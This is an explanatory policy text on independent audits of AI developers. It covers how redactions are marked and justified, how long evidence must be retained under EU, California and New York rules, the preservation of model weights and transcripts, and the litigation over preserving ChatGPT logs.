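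A note such as "two paragraphs on our training method, removed as a trade secret" would probably satisfy this requirement, but a blank space would not. The law covers the documents it requires developers to publish, not every report an outside auditor writes. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the justification, or the company to explain how the missing text affects the conclusions. Starting in 2029, AB 1405, the state's law on AI auditors, will require auditors to disclose material gaps in their evidence. This helps when the company hid something from the auditor, but may not help when the auditor saw it and left it out of the report.

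The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on the regulator. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted versions of their safety framework and their report on each model. They publish summaries if these are necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards. The code doesn't require them to mark each removal. Under the code, companies should also include available reports from outside evaluators in the model report, while respecting confidentiality and letting the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings.

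Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it. The company may remove confidential information and anything whose publication would create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. It must then send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator and explain why it removed the information.

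The platform can't veto the report or withdraw silently after a bad result, so it is difficult to suppress an audit. But only the regulators are sure to receive the reasons for redactions, and the Act doesn't require the platform to show the public where they are. Combining California's explanation of redactions with the European regulator's full copy would be better than either rule alone. Someone would still have to tell readers whether the redacted information affected the conclusion.

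### When a redaction is acceptable

Four conditions follow from what a reader needs to know.

The report should mark each redaction, ideally where it occurs, so that readers don't mistake the remaining text for the full report. It should also give a reason specific enough to dispute. An informed reader can work out what is missing from a reason like "would reveal how we filter training data", but not from "confidential", which fits almost anything a company hasn't published. Because readers can't check the reason themselves, someone independent who has read the full text should check it and say how the redacted evidence affects the conclusion.

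An auditor could meet the last condition by stating whether the company's edits changed the conclusion and whether the published evidence alone would support it. METR did something close to the second in its May review of Anthropic's staff survey, when it rejected the report's evidence but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. If an auditor writes "we conclude that the risk is low, but the public evidence does not show this", readers know how much they are taking on trust.

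METR saw the unredacted information in all five cases below, so the table leaves out the condition about an independent check.

| Case | Are the cuts marked? | What reason did readers get? | What did METR disclose about the effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Sato listed them in an online comment | Sensitive information in general | The cuts changed no conclusion |
| Review of sabotage report, October 2025 | Yes, in place | Misuse or commercial sensitivity | Two hidden items were material |
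| Review of sabotage report, March 2026 | Yes, but this does not cover private answers | One for each cut | The hidden passages had little influence |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Only if METR thought them highly relevant | No reason required for each cut | Nothing else important was missing, except where noted |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | METR disclosed that they were extensive | Publication could accelerate other developers | Most of the most informative evidence is hidden |

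The October 2025 review comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The March review does nearly as well on the five marked passages, but it falls short because Anthropic had a veto and the private answers were not examined. In the GPT-5 case, readers had to find a comment to learn what was missing, and they got no separate reason for each cut. METR had more control over the text of the Frontier Risk Report than in any of the earlier cases, but the report does worse at marking redactions and giving reasons for them, and a company could have withdrawn from it entirely without readers being told.

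The November assessment shows that an honest redaction can still leave readers with too little evidence. METR disclosed that important evidence was missing and the reason Anthropic gave, but a reader who doubts the estimate cannot test it against that evidence. For redactions this large, a second team that the company did not choose, such as a government tester, should read the full version and publish its own conclusion.

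The auditor and company could also agree on a date to reconsider each redaction. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years, and a security flaw is less dangerous once it is fixed. If a redaction is lifted, outside researchers could check the audit's original conclusion against the evidence, provided the company still has it.

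## How long evidence must be kept

The *retention period* is how long someone must keep a piece of evidence. Companies eventually delete most of their records, partly to save on storage and partly because old customer records are a privacy risk. Harm may be discovered long after the event, so a genuine and complete record may no longer exist when an auditor needs it.

| Rule | What must be kept | By whom | How long, and from when |
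| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity | The provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | The provider and the organisation using the system, for logs they control | At least six months; no start given |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation, including replaced versions | Developers that sign | At least ten years after the model's release |
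| EU code of practice | Records of safety and risk management | Developers that sign | At least ten years |
| EU code of practice | Reports of serious incidents | Developers that sign | At least five years |
| California, SB 53 | Information redacted from published safety documents | Frontier developers | Five years; no start given |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Frontier developers | Five years; no start given |
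| California, AB 1405 | Audit reports and the documentation behind the results | Registered AI auditors | At least ten years; no start given |

The AI Act's retention periods, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to the same dates as the logging duty, which is 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. According to the regulation's preamble (Council of the European Union, 2026), if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that type without new obligations until its design changes significantly. An older hiring tool could therefore stay in use for years with no duty under the Act to keep its logs.

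The retention periods in the GPAI Code of Practice bind only the companies that sign it. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the periods for safety records and incident reports, and A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* gives the period for model documentation.

AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their records for ten years. This requirement was in the version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and it remains in the enacted text in CalMatters. An auditor's records may therefore outlast the developer's. This helps only if the auditor took copies of the evidence, because an auditor who read the originals under supervision has only notes to keep.

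Five years can be too short for a model that stays in use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, doesn't specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a developer that published a redacted report in 2026 could delete the full version in 2031 while customers were still using the model. The California Legislature's earlier *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this by requiring developers to keep certain records for as long as the model was available plus five years. A developer that made a model available for six years would have had to keep those records for 11 years.

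An earlier New York State Senate text used the same formula for a developer's safety protocol. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with California's five-year period for redacted information. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

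SB 1047 also covered more kinds of evidence. Developers would have had to keep the unredacted audit report and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The retention rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only what a developer redacted from a document it published, so neither requires it to keep test transcripts that were never in the document.

### A harm discovered after 14 months

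Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to help choose between job applicants. (The case is invented.)

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 January 2028 | The provider puts the tool on the market |
| 6 March 2028 | The employer rejects 380 of 400 applicants on the tool's advice |
| 6 September 2028 | The provider and the employer delete the logs from 6 March |
| 6 May 2029 | A rejected applicant learns that the tool may have marked down people with gaps in employment |
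| 10 January 2038 | The provider's duty to keep the technical documentation ends |

An auditor who starts work in May 2029 will have missed the logs by eight months, but will still be able to read the documents for more than eight years.

| Claim | Best surviving evidence | Can the auditor still check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider tested the tool for bias before release | The dated test report | Yes, though the report may be wrong about the results |
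| The provider designed the tool to ignore gaps in employment | The design documents | Yes, but only for the design |
| The tool did ignore those gaps | The weights and software, if anyone kept them | Only by running the same version again |
| The employer used the version the provider had tested | A record of deployments, if it survived | Perhaps |
| A person reviewed every rejection | Emails that applicants kept | The emails might contradict it but can't support it |

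One applicant might still have two emails, the first confirming the application at 14:02:10 and the second rejecting it at 14:02:14. Nobody can review an application in four seconds, so the emails would contradict the last claim. To support the claim, the auditor would need a record of all 380 reviews. If the auditor has neither that record nor a pair of emails like these, the claim is undecidable in Zhao's sense, however precisely it is worded.

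Six months is only the minimum. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so an auditor can argue that a hiring tool needs longer if rejected applicants usually take a year to suspect anything. Suppose harms of some kind take 14 months on average to come to light and are equally likely to do so in any month. The share that someone discovers while logs kept for T months still exist is:

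1 − e^(−T/14)

The figures are 35 percent for six months, 58 percent for a year and 82 percent for two years. The auditor also needs time to request the logs before they are deleted.

Six months is too short even for the routine yearly audits Illinois will require. An auditor who arrives in December to check the whole year would find the logs from January to May gone. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission also warns in its guidance on serious incidents that signs of what led to an incident are often lost or overwritten before the provider learns of it, and considers it essential that providers track such information continuously.

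### Keeping enough to run the test again

The hiring tool's technical file might contain a report that the tool passed its bias test. If the test included no applicants with gaps in employment, or the grading program had a bug, the auditor may be unable to discover this from the report. Re-performance requires the things the report describes:

| What the company keeps | What the auditor can't do without it |
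| --- | --- |
| Model weights | Run the same model |
| Surrounding software, including prompts, filters and tools | Run it as the same system |
| Test set | Check the reported figure, as opposed to producing a new one |
| Grader | Tell a change in behaviour from a change in scoring |
| Raw transcripts | Regrade the original answers, or see what went wrong in them |

If a company will keep only one of these, it should usually be the transcripts, because an auditor can regrade them without rerunning the test. They also need little storage. A test of 1,000 conversations, each 4,096 tokens long, takes up about 16 megabytes at four characters per token.

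Weights are larger but still cheap to store. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, which costs under $200 a year to store at a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Protecting the weights from theft and keeping software and chips that can run them is harder. A company should therefore store the whole package together and run a short test from the stored copy, since an untested archive may be missing a file.

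None of the rules in the first table expressly requires a company to keep model weights, so auditors depend on voluntary promises. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the models' possible welfare. The promise is strong and covers the item that is hardest to replace, but an auditor would also need the prompts, filters and graders used at the time.

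OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media in April 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians, but an auditor could hardly enforce that statement. Public weights are easier to preserve, because the auditor can download a copy during the audit and keep it.

### When privacy law requires deletion

Transcripts from real use are the hardest evidence to keep lawfully. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can keep data that identifies people for no longer than needed for the purpose for which it holds the data. People can also ask a company to erase their data, though it can refuse in some cases, such as when it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. A possible future audit is a weak justification for keeping every conversation indefinitely.

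A fixed legal period makes retention easier to justify, because the company can point to a duty. The AI Act's six-month period is of limited help because data protection law can override it, and a company that keeps logs for longer has to justify the extra time itself.

The company can reduce the conflict by keeping different things for different periods. For example, it could keep:

- the full text of every conversation for six months
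- a random sample of one conversation in 1,000, with identifying details removed, for three years
- test results, system versions, counts and hashes for ten years

Suppose the service has 50 million conversations in a month, and a fault affects one in 5,000 of them, or 10,000 in total. Fourteen months later, the sample still contains about ten affected conversations. That is enough to show that the fault existed and estimate how common it was, but not to identify most of the people the fault harmed. The company has to draw the sample at random when the conversations take place, before anyone knows which ones will be embarrassing. It can then remove the remaining contents by destroying an encryption key, without breaking the log.

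### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States must normally stop deleting records that may be relevant to it. This is called a *legal hold*. The company identifies the relevant records, turns off their automatic deletion and tells the staff who hold them to keep them. The scope of a hold is often disputed. The largest such dispute over AI records so far concerned ChatGPT users' conversations.

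The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles without permission to build AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their work for its users. But OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

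OpenAI argued in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the plaintiffs wanted everyone's conversations but only speculated that some might help their case, and that the preservation order broke the company's privacy promises to users. The order did not affect enterprise and education customers, or business customers whose conversations OpenAI never stored. OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

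On 26 June, Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they had infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, ordinary deletion would remove the most relevant evidence first.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement reported in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it had to continue preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. In October, OpenAI said that it still held limited data from April to September 2025 and would not hand it to anyone at that time.

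The two sides also fought over older conversations that users had not deleted. The Times first sought 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that 99.99 percent of the logs were irrelevant and that producing them all would invade users' privacy.

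The publishers replied that they needed the logs to find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles and to test OpenAI's defences, including fair use (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Law360 reported that she found OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its own "exhaustive de-identification" were inadequate to protect users. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).

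An auditor would have wanted the whole sample too. Even by OpenAI's figure of 0.01 percent, 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. A search by OpenAI would have found only those that matched the search terms it chose, and nobody could have checked what the search missed without the other conversations.

But the sample, which covers December 2022 to November 2024, leaves out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Its size can't make up for that gap. If Stein's inference is right, infringement was more common in the missing chats than in the sample. The preservation order came too late to recover chats that users had deleted before the spring of 2025.

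In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. Later logs can't show what the system did without the filter. She postponed deciding whether to punish the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

On 9 July the news organisations filed a new motion for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also alleged that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data, and that it already had collections of searchable logs without names when it persuaded them and the court to accept a sample of 20 million. A lawyer for the New York Daily News said these misrepresentations had gone on for two years.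 *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment that day (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). These are one side's accusations, but the one about compression illustrates why a retention rule should require the company to keep records in a searchable form.

The preservation order was broader than an audit would normally justify. To estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles in deleted chats, OpenAI could have preserved a random one in 100 of those chats under supervision and deleted the rest to protect users' privacy. A sample would have been much less useful to a publisher looking for every copy of one article.

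### Deletion on schedule and deletion after a request

Private auditors can't order a legal hold, but they can write a similar requirement into the contract. The company should stop deleting the records in scope when it signs, or at the latest when it receives a request. Otherwise, automatic deletion can remove evidence during the audit without anyone intending it. If a company keeps logs for six months and an auditor asks for them on 1 March, the oldest are from 1 September. If the company delivers them on 31 March without pausing deletion, almost all the September logs are gone.

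When records have been deleted, the auditor usually cannot tell whether the claim is true, unless the surviving evidence contradicts it. This holds whatever the reason for the deletion. The reason matters more for how far the auditor should trust the company's other evidence.

| How the records disappeared | What it suggests | What the auditor should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the date set by a long-standing schedule | Nothing about concealment | Report the gap, and criticise the schedule if it is too short |
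| Automatically, after the auditor's request | Carelessness, or worse | Report a separate failure, and find out who knew of the request |
| After the company shortened its schedule following an incident | Possible concealment | Ask who made the change and why, and look for other copies |
| By hand, after the request, while similar records survived | Probable concealment | Rely less on the company's other evidence, and consider giving no conclusion |

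Privacy can explain some deletions during an audit. If a user asks a company to erase a conversation, the company may have to comply, so the contract should require it to tell the auditor and log the erasure. Privacy doesn't explain why a thousand records disappeared in one night when no users had asked for erasure.

To distinguish these cases, the auditor needs an old copy of the schedule, ideally with a trusted timestamp, and a log of what the company deleted and when. Records of the same age from other systems are a useful comparison. If the company says it deletes everything after six months but still has two-year-old billing logs, the schedule doesn't explain why the safety logs are missing. The auditor should also ask about backups and copies held by suppliers, since a file deleted in one place may survive in another, as Tesla's crash data did.
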